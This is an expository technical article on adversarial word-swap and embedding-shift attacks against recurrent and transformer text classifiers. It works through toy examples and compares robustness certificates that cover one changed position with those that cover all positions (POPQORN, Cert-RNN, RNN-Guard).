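# Multi-step adversarial perturbations and per-position robustness guarantees in sequence models

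## Sequence classifiers, small input changes and robustness certificates

A sequence classifier is a program that assigns an ordered list of items to one of a few classes, with each item filling one position in the sequence. The items may be the words of a film review, the frames of a recording or the readings of a sensor. Neural networks classify ordinary sequences well, but an attacker can often change the predicted class by altering an input so slightly that a person would still classify it the same way. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration of a specified kind can change the predicted class of a given input.

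A robustness certificate's guarantee depends on the kind of input change it covers. Some well-known certificates for sequence models cover a change at one position at a time, while practical attacks tend to keep changing positions until the predicted class flips. This raises the question of whether several changes together can flip a prediction that no single change can.

### From words to a class

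A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word by its embedding, a vector of some fifty to several hundred numbers. A recurrent network then goes through the embeddings in order and carries a second vector, the hidden state, from each position to the next. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, give the update for the simplest kind, which with its constant terms merged into one is

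$$h^{(t)} = \tanh\left(W_x x^{(t)} + W_h h^{(t-1)} + b\right).$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the embedding at position $t$ and $h^{(t-1)}$ is the hidden state from the previous position. Training sets the matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the vector $b$, which are the same at every position. The function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The hidden state usually starts at zero. After the last position $T$, the network computes one score per class, $y = W_o h^{(T)} + b_o$, and predicts the class with the highest score. An early word therefore affects the prediction only through the chain of hidden states from its position to the last. Two common variants, the LSTM and the GRU, add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the state to control how much old content each step keeps.

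In each layer, a transformer recomputes the vector at every position as a weighted mix of the vectors at all positions, and it computes the weights from those same vectors. A change at one position can therefore affect every other position within a single layer, through both the mixed vectors and the weights, without passing along a chain of positions.

For either architecture, the key quantity is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A prediction is correct when the margin is positive, and an attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

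### What the attacker may change

A threat model defines the changes an attacker may make, including what counts as a change, how large it may be and how many positions the attacker may alter. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks on text by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences, and by whether the attacker can see the network's parameters (white-box) or only query it (black-box). Access to the parameters matters for attacks but hardly at all for certificates, because a proof about every allowed input holds however much the attacker knows.

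The certificates discussed here cover two kinds of change. One is a small shift of an embedding, in which the attacker may move the vector at a position to any point within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the original. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, no coordinate may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The shifted vector need not be the embedding of any real word.

The other is a swap, where the attacker replaces a word with one from a list of allowed substitutes. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) builds each list from the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space designed to keep antonyms apart. It discards neighbours beyond a distance limit and, at test time, swaps that make the text much less probable under a language model. It also defines every swap relative to the original text. The earlier attack it builds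 on could change the same word several times, and the word's meaning drifted.

A shift can move a word's embedding to any point within a given radius, so a certificate for shifts covers a swap from one word to another only if the substitute's embedding lies within that radius. A small radius may contain no other word. Results for swaps and shifts are therefore not interchangeable, even on the same reviews.

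The budget $k$ is the maximum number of positions the attacker may change. *SAFER* (2020), a paper on certifying text classifiers against synonym swaps, uses this threat model. The attacker may replace at most a fixed number of the $L$ words in a sentence, each with a word from that word's synonym set. If $k = 1$, the attacker can change only one position, and if $k = L$, it can change all of them at once.

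Early work on recurrent networks stressed the smallest budget, changing a single word. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, argue that the least noticeable attack on a text may be the one that changes the fewest words, and that it is therefore critical to measure how hard a single word is to manipulate. Their formulas also handle a shift at every position. Zhang and colleagues observe that most practical attacks accumulate changes, because changing one position is often not enough. One example is TextFooler, which Goyal and colleagues describe as ranking the words of a text by importance and greedily replacing them with synonyms until the label changes.

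### One swap, then three

Jia and colleagues illustrate the attack with three word swaps, replacing "best" with "better", "films" with "movies" and "made" with "delivered". An attacker could make all three in a short review such as "one of the best films ever made".

This toy network uses invented numbers and is small enough to work through by hand. Each embedding is a single number: 1.0 for "best", 0.2 for "films", 0.2 for "made" and 0 for the other four words. The substitutes are embedded as 0.6 ("better"), −0.1 ("movies") and −0.1 ("delivered"). Both weights are 1 and $b$ is 0, so the update is $h^{(t)} = \tanh(x^{(t)} + h^{(t-1)})$. The score for "positive" is the final hidden state, and the score for "negative" is always 0.35.

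On the clean review, the hidden state stays at 0 for three words and then jumps to tanh(1.0) = 0.76 at "best". It falls to 0.74 at "films" and 0.63 at "ever", then rises to a final value of tanh(0.2 + 0.63) = 0.68 at "made". The margin is 0.68 − 0.35 = 0.33, so the classifier predicts "positive".

| Review | Final hidden state | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| one of the best films ever made | 0.68 | 0.33 |
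| one of the **better** films ever made | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| one of the best **movies** ever made | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| one of the best films ever **delivered** | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| one of the **better movies** ever **delivered** | 0.28 | −0.07 |

No single swap or pair of swaps flips the prediction. The most damaging pair, "movies" with "delivered", still leaves a margin of 0.05. All three swaps together turn the review negative, so the answer to the question is yes for this network and this review. Testing the swaps one by one and adding up the drops would not have revealed this, because the separate drops total about 0.3, which is less than the clean margin of 0.33, but together the swaps reduce the margin by 0.40.

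Trained text classifiers can be fooled by one word substitution or by many. Jia and colleagues report that a normally trained classifier labelled a review negative when it contained "I've finally found a movie worse than" and positive when "discovered" replaced "found". The attack that fooled the classifier on another review changed 15 words. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) prints two full film reviews before and after an attack. Five swaps change the first review's label from positive, at 71% confidence, to negative at 51%, and nine change the second's from positive at 93% to negative at 58%. Both altered reviews still read as praise, though fewer swaps might also have changed the labels.

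### What a certificate proves

Testing random alterations is a poor way to find out whether an input is safe. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) concludes that for a well-trained model, adversarial examples exist close to almost every normal input but make up only a very small share of the allowed substitutions. Random trials will therefore usually miss them, though a deliberate search may find them. Even if a deliberate search finds none, that doesn't prove the input is safe, because a better search might have found one.

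To find a certificate, which is a proof of robustness, a program called a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all inputs in the stated set. If that bound is positive, no allowed change can flip the prediction.

The toy network shows how such a proof can work and how it can fall short. The slope of tanh is at most 1 and both weights equal 1, so moving one embedding moves the hidden state at that position by at most the same distance. Later steps can preserve or shrink this change but cannot enlarge it. The margin therefore cannot drop by more than the total distance the attacker moves the embeddings. This gives a crude verifier that certifies the prediction whenever the total movement is less than the clean margin of 0.33.

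Swapping "films" for "movies" or "made" for "delivered" moves an embedding by 0.3, and the verifier certifies the review against either swap alone. Swapping "best" for "better" moves an embedding by 0.4, and the verifier cannot certify the review against it, although the true drop is only 0.04. The verifier gives the same result for all three swaps together, which move the embeddings by 1.0 in total, but in that case the danger is real.

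This kind of verifier is sound, meaning that every input it certifies is robust. It is incomplete because it fails to certify some robust inputs. Jia and colleagues explain this in terms of sets. Their method computes a set of outcomes that contains everything the allowed inputs can produce, and usually more. If every outcome in this set is correct, then so is every outcome the allowed inputs can produce. But a wrong outcome in the set may be one that no allowed input produces.

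Verifiers for full-sized networks are much less crude than a single slope argument, but they also overestimate the worst case. Most of them replace each curved function, such as tanh, with a relaxation, which is a region between straight lines that encloses the curve. Interval and zonotope methods are two ways of keeping track of these regions. Each region includes points that are not on the curve, and the error this introduces builds up from step to step. The gap between the computed bound and the true worst case is called the looseness of the verifier. Zhang and colleagues add that a wider range of inputs makes the relaxation worse, because a long stretch of curve is further from a straight line than a short one.

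Some looseness is unavoidable in certificates for networks of realistic size. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness for deep networks, divides verifiers into complete ones, which settle every case, and incomplete ones, which solve an easier problem but fail to certify some robust inputs. Complete verification does not scale to large networks. The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which a proof goes through. The survey cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

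### Certified and empirical robust accuracy

Researchers want to know a model's true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. All but very short texts have too many combinations of changes to check, so researchers report a lower and an upper bound instead.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable input. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a particular attack fails to break, is an upper bound, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* divides inputs in the same way, reporting for each model the percentage with "an adversarial example found" and the percentage "certified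 to be robust". The remaining inputs are undecided because the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier could not prove robustness.

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the two figures are more informative when they are close together. Jia and colleagues tested film-review classifiers on 1,000 reviews, allowing word substitutions at every position. Their attack was a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a review and recombines them over 40 rounds. A convolutional network (a model that slides a small window along the text) trained with certification in mind had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy under attack of 75.0%, so its true robust accuracy on those reviews is known to within one percentage point. The same kind of network, trained instead on extra copies of the reviews with random substitutions, had a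 certified accuracy of 0.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.2%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might break more of the reviews, or that their bounds might be loose for this model.

Zhang and colleagues report an even wider gap for small shifts of the embedding at every position. An LSTM they trained on adversarial examples classified 62.14% of film reviews correctly under attack, but their verifier could certify only 0.65%. Either number alone would badly misrepresent what is known about the model's robustness.

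Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are easy to confuse. Bouri and Saoud write in their introduction that their training method reaches 84.3% certified robust accuracy on film reviews, about 16.7 points above a rival method. Their results table, however, gives 84.3% as the accuracy of their networks under one particular attack. The rival's LSTM scores 67.6% in the same column, exactly 16.7 points lower. Under a different attack, Bouri and Saoud's own LSTM falls to 76.8%. The 84.3% is an empirical figure and so an upper bound on robustness, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

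## What a one-position certificate proves and what it leaves open

A certified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the verifier checked. For sequence models, two sets of inputs matter. The one-position set contains every input that differs from the clean input at no more than one position, within the change allowed there. The all-position set contains every input that keeps each position within its allowed change, so any number of positions can change at once. Zhang and colleagues call these sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ and prove that $S_1$ lies strictly inside $S_2$. A certificate for $S_2$ therefore also covers $S_1$, but a certificate for $S_1$ does not cover inputs with changes at two or more positions.

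### A cross inside a square

Let $X_c$ be a clean input with $T$ positions. Let $S^{(t)}$ be the set of values the attacker may place at position $t$, which is every vector within $\varepsilon$ of the clean embedding $x_c^{(t)}$. Then

$$S_1=\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\left\{X:\ x^{(t)}\in S^{(t)},\ x^{(s)}=x_c^{(s)}\ \text{for all } s\neq t\right\},\qquad S_2=S^{(1)}\times S^{(2)}\times\cdots\times S^{(T)}.$$

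$S_1$ is a union over positions: the attacker picks one position and an allowed value for it, and every other position keeps its clean value. $S_2$ is a product: the attacker picks an allowed value at every position independently. The clean value is allowed, so $S_2$ includes inputs with any number of changed positions, from none to all. The budget $k$ is 1 for $S_1$ and $T$ for $S_2$. The subscript in $S_2$ does not mean two changes.

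For an input of two words whose embeddings are single numbers, both sets can be drawn on a plane, with the first word's shift on the horizontal axis, the second word's shift on the vertical axis, and the clean input at the centre. An attacker who can change only the first word moves along a horizontal line from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and one who can change only the second moves along a vertical line of the same length. These two lines form a cross, which is $S_1$. $S_2$ is the square around the cross, including its interior. The points of the square furthest from the cross are its four corners, where both words have moved by the full $\varepsilon$. The larger region is a square because Zhang and colleagues' definition limits each position separately, although they draw it as a circle.

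$S_1$ is a proper subset of $S_2$ when the input has at least two positions. An input on one arm of the cross has a single changed position, within its limit, and clean values elsewhere, so it also belongs to $S_2$. An input in which every position differs from its clean value by an allowed amount belongs to $S_2$ but not to $S_1$, because more than one position has changed.

The first half of the theorem holds because a classifier that is correct on all of $S_2$ is correct on every subset of $S_2$, including $S_1$. The second half is that robustness on $S_1$ does not imply robustness on $S_2$. For this, Zhang and colleagues argue only that the remaining inputs are "uncertain" and may include adversarial examples. That is true, but a full proof needs a classifier that is robust on $S_1$ and fails somewhere in $S_2$. The toy network in the previous section is an example, with word swaps in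 place of shifts, because no single swap flipped its prediction but three together did. Two simpler classifiers show separate ways this can happen.

### Two classifiers that pass every one-position check

The first classifier adds up the effects of the changes. It reads three words, and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ measure how far the attacker has moved each one, from 0 for the clean word to 1 for the largest allowed change. The margin is

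$$M = 1 - 0.4\,(d_1+d_2+d_3).$$

One full change leaves a margin of 0.6, two leave 0.2 and three leave −0.2. Every one-position check passes comfortably, but the prediction flips when all three words change.

In this case the one-position results are enough to predict the failure. If the clean margin is $m$ and each change lowers it by at most $c$, whatever else has changed, the prediction stays the same after $k$ changes as long as $kc < m$. Here that condition holds for $k=2$ and fails for $k=3$. But the calculation requires knowing the size of the drop and that the drops add, and the statement "no single change flips the prediction" includes neither.

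The second classifier reads two words, and its margin is

$$M = 1 - 2\,d_1 d_2.$$

If either word is clean, the product is zero and the margin is 1, but the margin falls to −1 when both words change fully. The table compares this classifier with one whose margin is 1 on every input.

| First word | Second word | Margin of the interacting classifier | Margin of the constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
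| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
| changed | clean | 1 | 1 |
| clean | changed | 1 | 1 |
| changed | changed | −1 | 1 |

A formula that uses only the margins after single changes must give the same result for both classifiers, because those margins are identical. It therefore cannot predict the interacting classifier's margin of −1. If the formula certifies both, the interacting classifier's certificate is false. Otherwise, the other classifier goes without a certificate even though no attacker can fool it.

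A larger clean margin or a smaller one-position drop would not rule out a two-position attack. In the interacting classifier, the one-position drop is zero however far the attacker moves a single word, so the certified radius for one position is unlimited. Yet moving both words by 0.71 is enough to flip the prediction. The same construction can turn any classifier that is robust on the cross into one with identical margins on the cross and a negative margin at a corner. A sound verifier for $S_2$ must therefore use information about how the network behaves off the cross.

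### When one-position bounds add up

Any change to several positions can be broken into steps that each change one. Let $X_0$ be the clean input and let $X_t$ be the input in which the first $t$ positions have the attacker's values and the rest are clean, so that $X_T$ is the finished adversarial example. Then

$$M(X_0)-M(X_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[M(X_{t-1})-M(X_t)\right].$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact for every classifier, including the interacting one. Each bracket is the effect of changing a single position, so one might try to bound each bracket with a one-position result and add the bounds.

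A bound proved only at the clean input covers the first step but none of the later ones, because only the first step starts from the clean input. The two inputs compared in the second step both contain the attacker's value at position 1, and those compared in the last step may differ from the clean input at every earlier position. In the interacting classifier, the first step changes the output by 0 and the second changes it by 2.

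The toy network lies between the two extremes. Its clean margin is about 0.332. The next table gives the drop in margin from each of the three swaps when it is the only swap, when the attacker makes the swaps in reading order, and when it is made with whichever combination of the other swaps makes it most damaging.

| Swap | Alone | In reading order | Worst context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "best" to "better" | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.117 |
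| "films" to "movies" | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| "made" to "delivered" | 0.195 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Total | 0.301 | 0.400 | 0.510 |

A one-position analysis yields the "alone" column, while the entries in the middle column add up to the true drop. The first entries agree because the first step starts from the clean review. The later entries differ because each later step starts from a review that earlier steps have already changed.

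Bounds that hold in every context can be summed safely. Suppose that for each position $t$ a verifier finds a number $B_t$ such that changing position $t$ never lowers the margin by more than $B_t$, whatever allowed values the other positions hold. Every bracket in the sum is then at most $B_t$, wherever its step starts, and so

$$M(X)\ \geq\ M(X_c)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_t\qquad\text{for every } X \text{ in } S_2.$$

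If the attacker has a budget of $k$, only the $k$ largest $B_t$ count. The crude verifier in the previous section worked this way because its limit on the effect of each swap held no matter how many earlier words had changed.

The total in the last column of the table, 0.510, is a valid bound on the drop, but it exceeds the true worst case by more than a quarter. Each swap does the most damage when the other two are already in place. Only the last swap is made in that context, whatever the order, but the sum counts all three as if they came last. A bound computed this way can still certify the review against some attacks. If the attacker may make only the swaps to "movies" and "delivered", the worst-context drops total about 0.31, which is below the clean margin of 0.332, so the review is certifiably safe from that pair.

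Ko and colleagues use a sum of this form in CLEVER-RNN, a robustness score they adapted from one for image classifiers and compared with their own certificates. For each position, the score takes the maximum rate at which the margin can change as that position's embedding moves, over inputs in which all positions vary. It then divides the clean margin by the sum of these rates. Because each maximum allows for changes at the other positions, the result would be a valid radius for the all-position set if the rates were exact or too high. But CLEVER-RNN only estimates the rates, so Ko and colleagues list its radii as uncertified.

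One-position certificates are easy to extend to several positions when the margin is linear in the embeddings, because the effect of moving one embedding then doesn't depend on the others. If each of the $T$ positions can move by $\varepsilon$ on its own without flipping the prediction, all of them can move by $\varepsilon/T$ together. They can usually move further, because $\varepsilon/T$ is the radius we get by treating every position as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive one.

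### What POPQORN and Cert-RNN certified

POPQORN, the 2019 method of Ko and colleagues, has bounds that let every position shift by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time, although it is often described as a one-position certificate. Ko and colleagues add that the derivation also works when only some positions change. In their first experiment, they trained twelve recurrent networks to read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces and certified them with all the pieces changing together. For a plain recurrent network with 32 hidden units that read four pieces, the certified radius averaged 0.0190 per pixel.

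Ko and colleagues then perturbed one position at a time and held the others constant. In an experiment on digits recorded as sequences of pen movements, they computed a separate radius for each movement and found that later movements could generally change more without affecting the class. They did the same for each word of a question, using an LSTM that classifies questions by the kind of answer they call for. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. They interpreted these radii as a sign of which words matter most to the classifier. They perturbed single words in the text experiment because they had inconspicuous attacks in mind.

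Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, made the one-position set their main threat model and gave the similar reason that attackers usually change as few words or pixels as they can. Their verifier encloses the allowed inputs in a zonotope, a symmetric region with flat sides, and passes it through the network. To certify a review, the method varies one position at a time, holds the others at their clean values and searches for the largest $\varepsilon$ that the verifier can prove safe. The search starts at 0.5 and makes twelve successively smaller adjustments, which determine the radius to within about 0.0001. The smallest of the $T$ radii becomes the radius of the whole review. Taking the minimum is exactly right because the one-position set is the union of the sets for each position, and the union is safe at a given radius when each of those sets is.

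Du and colleagues ran this procedure on film reviews averaging 22 words, online comments averaging 34 words and web addresses averaging 48 characters, where each character is a position. The networks had 32 hidden units. The table gives the mean certified radius for one changed position, over 1,000 correctly classified inputs. A larger radius means the verifier proved a stronger guarantee for the same network.

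| Task | Network | POPQORN | Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Plain recurrent | 0.0091 | 0.0207 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | not run | 0.0080 |
| Toxic comments | Plain recurrent | 0.0190 | 0.0332 |
| Toxic comments | LSTM | not run | 0.0117 |
| Malicious web addresses | Plain recurrent | 0.0282 | 0.0361 |
| Malicious web addresses | LSTM | not run | 0.0097 |

The POPQORN column has gaps because POPQORN needed more than 24 hours to certify an LSTM on these datasets, even for a single word.

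Du and colleagues print a 17-word comment, correctly classified as toxic by an LSTM, in which the writer calls an idea stupid and complains that it only adds junk to a good page. An attacker can shift "stupid" by up to 0.0178 in every coordinate, or "page" by up to 0.0564, without changing the classification. These are the smallest and largest of the comment's 17 certified radii, one for each word. The 17 proofs do not cover an attacker who shifts both words, even by less than these amounts.

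Du and colleagues tested the all-position set in a preliminary run on handwritten digits, using plain recurrent networks with 32 hidden units. For a network that reads an image in two pieces, the mean certified radius fell from 0.0157 when one piece may change to 0.0126 when both may. For a network that reads 14 pieces, it fell from 0.0270 to 0.0127 when all may change. Two other rows look misprinted, and one of them gives 0.0044 as the mean, the standard deviation and the running time, but the readable rows all show a smaller radius when every piece may change. The drop for the 14-piece network is much smaller than the 14-fold reduction possible in the linear case, which would be consistent with a few pieces accounting for most of the network's sensitivity. The main experiments include no comparable run on text, so these figures are little help in estimating how far the radii for reviews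 or comments would fall.

Restricting the attacker to one position did not save computation either. For a 22-word review, the search runs the verifier 12 times per word, or 264 times in all, whereas a search over the all-position set needs 12 runs. The reported time for the 14-piece network was also longer for one changed piece (13.4 minutes) than for all of them (32 seconds).

Du and colleagues state that only Cert-RNN appears in the all-position run because POPQORN cannot handle that threat model. The formulas and first experiment of Ko and colleagues contradict this claim about POPQORN.

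### The charge of a "severe vulnerability"

Zhang and colleagues say they found a "severe vulnerability" in both earlier methods. They argue that a model certified against changes at one position may still have an adversarial example with changes at several. The two small classifiers above show that this can happen, so a one-position certificate gives no guarantee against an attacker who can change more than one position.

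It is not a flaw in the proofs, however. A flaw would mean that some input inside the certified set flips the prediction, and Zhang and colleagues report no such input. The adversarial example in their illustration lies off the cross, which a one-position certificate does not cover. Their experiments on models trained with the earlier methods test how far one-position training protects against larger attacks, not whether the certificates are valid.

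The charge is especially inaccurate for POPQORN, because its formulas already cover changes at every position. For the same reason, the claim that RNN-Guard is the first method to certify robustness against changes at several positions is too strong. Four years before RNN-Guard, Ko and colleagues certified recurrent image classifiers against changes at every position, and Du and colleagues made their preliminary run two years before it. RNN-Guard's contribution is a way to compute tighter bounds for such changes and a way to train networks on those bounds.

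Zhang and colleagues have a point that readers can easily mistake one guarantee for the other, and some of the wording in *Cert-RNN* makes this easier. Du and colleagues say their search finds the "maximal robustness bound against any adversarial attack". They also define an input's certified radius as the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the prediction holds however the coordinates change, as long as each stays within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For a sequence, that definition describes $S_2$. The restriction to one changed position appears in the implementation details. A reader who knew only the definition would think that every word of a typical film review could shift by the mean radius of 0.0207 at once without changing the prediction, but the proof allows only one word to shift.

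The argument that attackers prefer to change few words only partly supports a one-position certificate. The certificate proves that an attacker limited to the given radius must change at least two positions to succeed, which fully protects against someone who cannot or will not change a second word. But an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible still wants the attack to work, and will change a second word if one is not enough. DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, two text attacks that Zhang and colleagues cite, work this way. Against the additive classifier, such an attack would fail after its first and second changes and succeed with its third.

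## How changes at several positions combine inside the model

When an attacker alters a second position, the new change may add to the first, partly cancel it, or combine with it to do damage that neither does alone, depending on the network's computations. In a recurrent network, every change reaches the prediction through the hidden state, so we can bound the joint effect by tracking how far that state drifts from its value on the unaltered input.

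### How far the hidden state can drift

Run the plain recurrent network twice, once on the clean input and once on an altered one. Let $d_t$ be the largest difference, in any coordinate, between the two hidden states after position $t$. Both runs start from the same state, so $d_0=0$. At position $t$, the numbers that enter tanh differ between the two runs by

$$W_x\left(x^{(t)}-x_c^{(t)}\right)+W_h\left(h^{(t-1)}-h_c^{(t-1)}\right).$$

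The constant $b$ is the same in both runs and cancels. No coordinate of the embedding has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, so the first term is at most $L_x\varepsilon$ in any coordinate, where $L_x$ is the largest factor by which $W_x$ can magnify a difference. For differences measured coordinate by coordinate, $L_x$ is the largest sum of absolute values along a row of $W_x$. The same calculation on $W_h$ gives $L_h$. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so tanh cannot enlarge the difference, and therefore

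$$d_t\ \leq\ L_x\varepsilon+L_h\,d_{t-1}.$$

Each step adds at most $L_x\varepsilon$ of new deviation and multiplies the old deviation by at most $L_h$. If the attacker changes only position $t$, the deviation passes through $T-t$ further steps and ends at no more than $L_x\varepsilon L_h^{T-t}$. If the attacker changes every position, the recurrence adds one such term for each:

$$d_T\ \leq\ L_x\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_h^{\,T-t}\ =\ L_x\varepsilon\,\frac{1-L_h^{T}}{1-L_h}\qquad (L_h\neq 1).$$

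For $L_h=1$ the sum is $T L_x\varepsilon$, and with a budget of $k$ only the $k$ largest terms count. We can add the terms because each one holds for any values at the other positions. To bound the drop in margin against a rival class, we multiply $d_T$ by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' rows of $W_o$.

The table gives the bound on $d_T$ for a 20-word input with $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $L_x=1$.

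| $L_h$ | Worst single change | Worst five changes | All twenty | All twenty ÷ worst single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.030 (last word) | 0.123 | 0.264 | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.030 (any word) | 0.150 | 0.600 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 0.183 (first word) | 0.765 | 1.72 | 9.4 |

When $L_h$ is 0.9, old deviations shrink, and a change to the first word contributes only 0.004 by the end. When $L_h$ is 1.1, they grow, so changing the first word can do the most damage. The ratio in the last column peaks at $L_h=1$, where all positions count equally and twenty changes can do twenty times the damage of one. At other values, positions near one end of the sequence dominate, and as the text gets longer the ratio levels off at 10 for $L_h=0.9$ and 11 for $L_h=1.1$.

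The bound levels off only when $L_h$ is below 1. With $L_h=1.1$, it reaches 2.14 after two more words. A bound that large is useless because every coordinate of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so two states can never differ by more than 2.

### Why the real drift is usually smaller

These figures are all upper bounds. The recurrence uses the steepest slope of tanh at every step, but tanh flattens as its input moves away from zero. At an input of 2 its slope is 0.07, so a hidden unit there passes on only about 7% of a small change. $L_h$ also describes the worst combination of differences, which the actual deviation may never match.

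Changes at different positions can also push the state in opposite directions and partly cancel. An attacker will try to avoid this, and has a good chance of succeeding if they can shift embeddings freely. If they can only swap words, they are limited to the directions that the available substitutes produce.

Flattening doesn't always protect the classifier, though, because an early change can move the state off the flat part of the curve, so that later changes have more effect. This happened in the toy network that read "one of the best films ever made". The slope of tanh at the last word was 0.54 on the clean review and 0.92 after all three swaps, so the last step passed on more of the attacker's changes. The three swaps together therefore caused a larger drop than the sum of their separate drops. The recurrence bound allows for this compounding because it uses the maximum slope at every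 step.

### Gates and attention multiply changed quantities

The plain network adds the contribution of the new word to that of the old state before it applies tanh. LSTMs and transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on altered inputs. An LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell state $c^{(t)}$, next to the hidden state and, in the equations that Zhang and colleagues use, updates it by

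$$c^{(t)}=f^{(t)}\odot c^{(t-1)}+i^{(t)}\odot g^{(t)}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The vector $g^{(t)}$ holds new content, the input gate $i^{(t)}$ controls how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate $f^{(t)}$ controls how much old content stays. The network computes both gates from the current word and the previous hidden state. A change to the current word therefore alters the forget gate, while a change to an earlier word alters the content that this gate multiplies. If the gate moves by $\Delta f$ and the content by $\Delta c$, their product moves by

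$$(f+\Delta f)(c+\Delta c)-fc\ =\ c\,\Delta f+f\,\Delta c+\Delta f\,\Delta c.$$

The last term is zero unless both have changed, and it can account for almost the whole effect. Suppose that on the clean text a cell holds 0 and its forget gate at the next step is 0.01. Changing only the first word puts 0.8 into the cell, but the gate keeps only 0.008 of it. Changing only the second word raises the gate to 0.9, which has no effect because the cell is empty. With both changes, the cell carries 0.72 forward. A trained LSTM could use this mechanism to implement the interacting classifier described earlier.

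Gates also complicate the recurrence. An LSTM multiplies its old cell content by the forget gate, which the attacker can influence, so a safe bound must use the highest gate value the attacker can reach. If that value is close to 1, old changes hardly fade. The GRU has the same problem because one of its gates multiplies the previous hidden state.

Attention involves more of these products. A transformer computes three vectors from each position, called its query, key and value. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. Softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at $i$ is the weighted sum of the values. If the attacker changes both positions, both factors of the score change, and the resulting weight multiplies a value that may have changed too. Changing any third position also alters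 the weights, because softmax divides by a sum that depends on that position's key.

Suppose position $i$ attends to two positions, the first with value 1 and the second with value 0. On the clean text, the query at $i$ and both keys are single numbers equal to 0, so both scores are 0 and the output is 0.5. Raising only the query to 2, or only the first key to 2, leaves both scores at 0. Raising both to 2 gives the first position a score of 4 and increases the output to 0.98.

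In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) identified these products and the links between all positions as the two main obstacles to certifying transformers. They certified small sentiment classifiers against shifts at one or two positions, limiting the straight-line distance each embedding could move. For a one-layer model on Yelp reviews of businesses, the average certified radius was 0.483 for one position and 0.290 for two. For a three-layer model on sentences from film reviews, the averages were 0.173 and 0.083.

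In a linear model with equally sensitive positions, changing a second position would halve the radius, so adding the effects of the two changes is enough to explain most of this fall. The comparison is rough because Shi and colleagues used only ten sentences per test, with up to 32 words when one position changed and up to 16 when two did. A certified radius also depends on how loose the verifier's bounds are.

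### How attacks search over several positions

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding an attacker's best changes to at most $m$ positions is NP-hard in general. They show that a fast algorithm for this problem would also quickly solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. Practical attacks therefore use faster methods that may miss the best set of changes.

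Many attacks on text, like TextFooler, rank the words and then change them in turn. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) says that TextFooler scores each word by how much the probability of the correct class falls when that word is missing, and picks substitutes with similar embeddings. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes a similar attack on a sentence containing "hate" and "awful". The attack replaces "hate" with "abhor", moves on to "awful", and stops at the smallest number of changes that works for this order of words, though a different selection might need fewer.

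Such a ranking is limited because it comes from testing one position at a time. For the interacting classifier, it gives both words a score of zero.

If the attacker can see the parameters, the gradient of the margin shows how sensitive it is to every coordinate of every embedding. The network yields all these sensitivities in one backward calculation, so moving every embedding costs about as much as moving one. For small shifts $\delta_t$,

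$$M(X)\ \approx\ M(X_c)+\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\cdot\delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at position $t$. The approximate margin falls fastest when every coordinate moves by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its gradient. An attack usually takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls any coordinate that has moved too far back to its limit.

The approximation contains no interaction, because each position contributes a separate term. Lei and colleagues show that this makes the search for swaps easy, since the attacker only has to pick the $m$ positions with the largest terms. They also warn that the approximation is accurate only near the clean embeddings, while synonyms can be far apart in embedding space. Recomputing the gradient after each step lets the attack account for interactions, because later gradients are computed at an input that has already changed.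 But at the clean input, the interacting classifier's gradient is zero for both words, so an attack that starts exactly there never moves. Starting from a random point in the allowed region avoids this problem.

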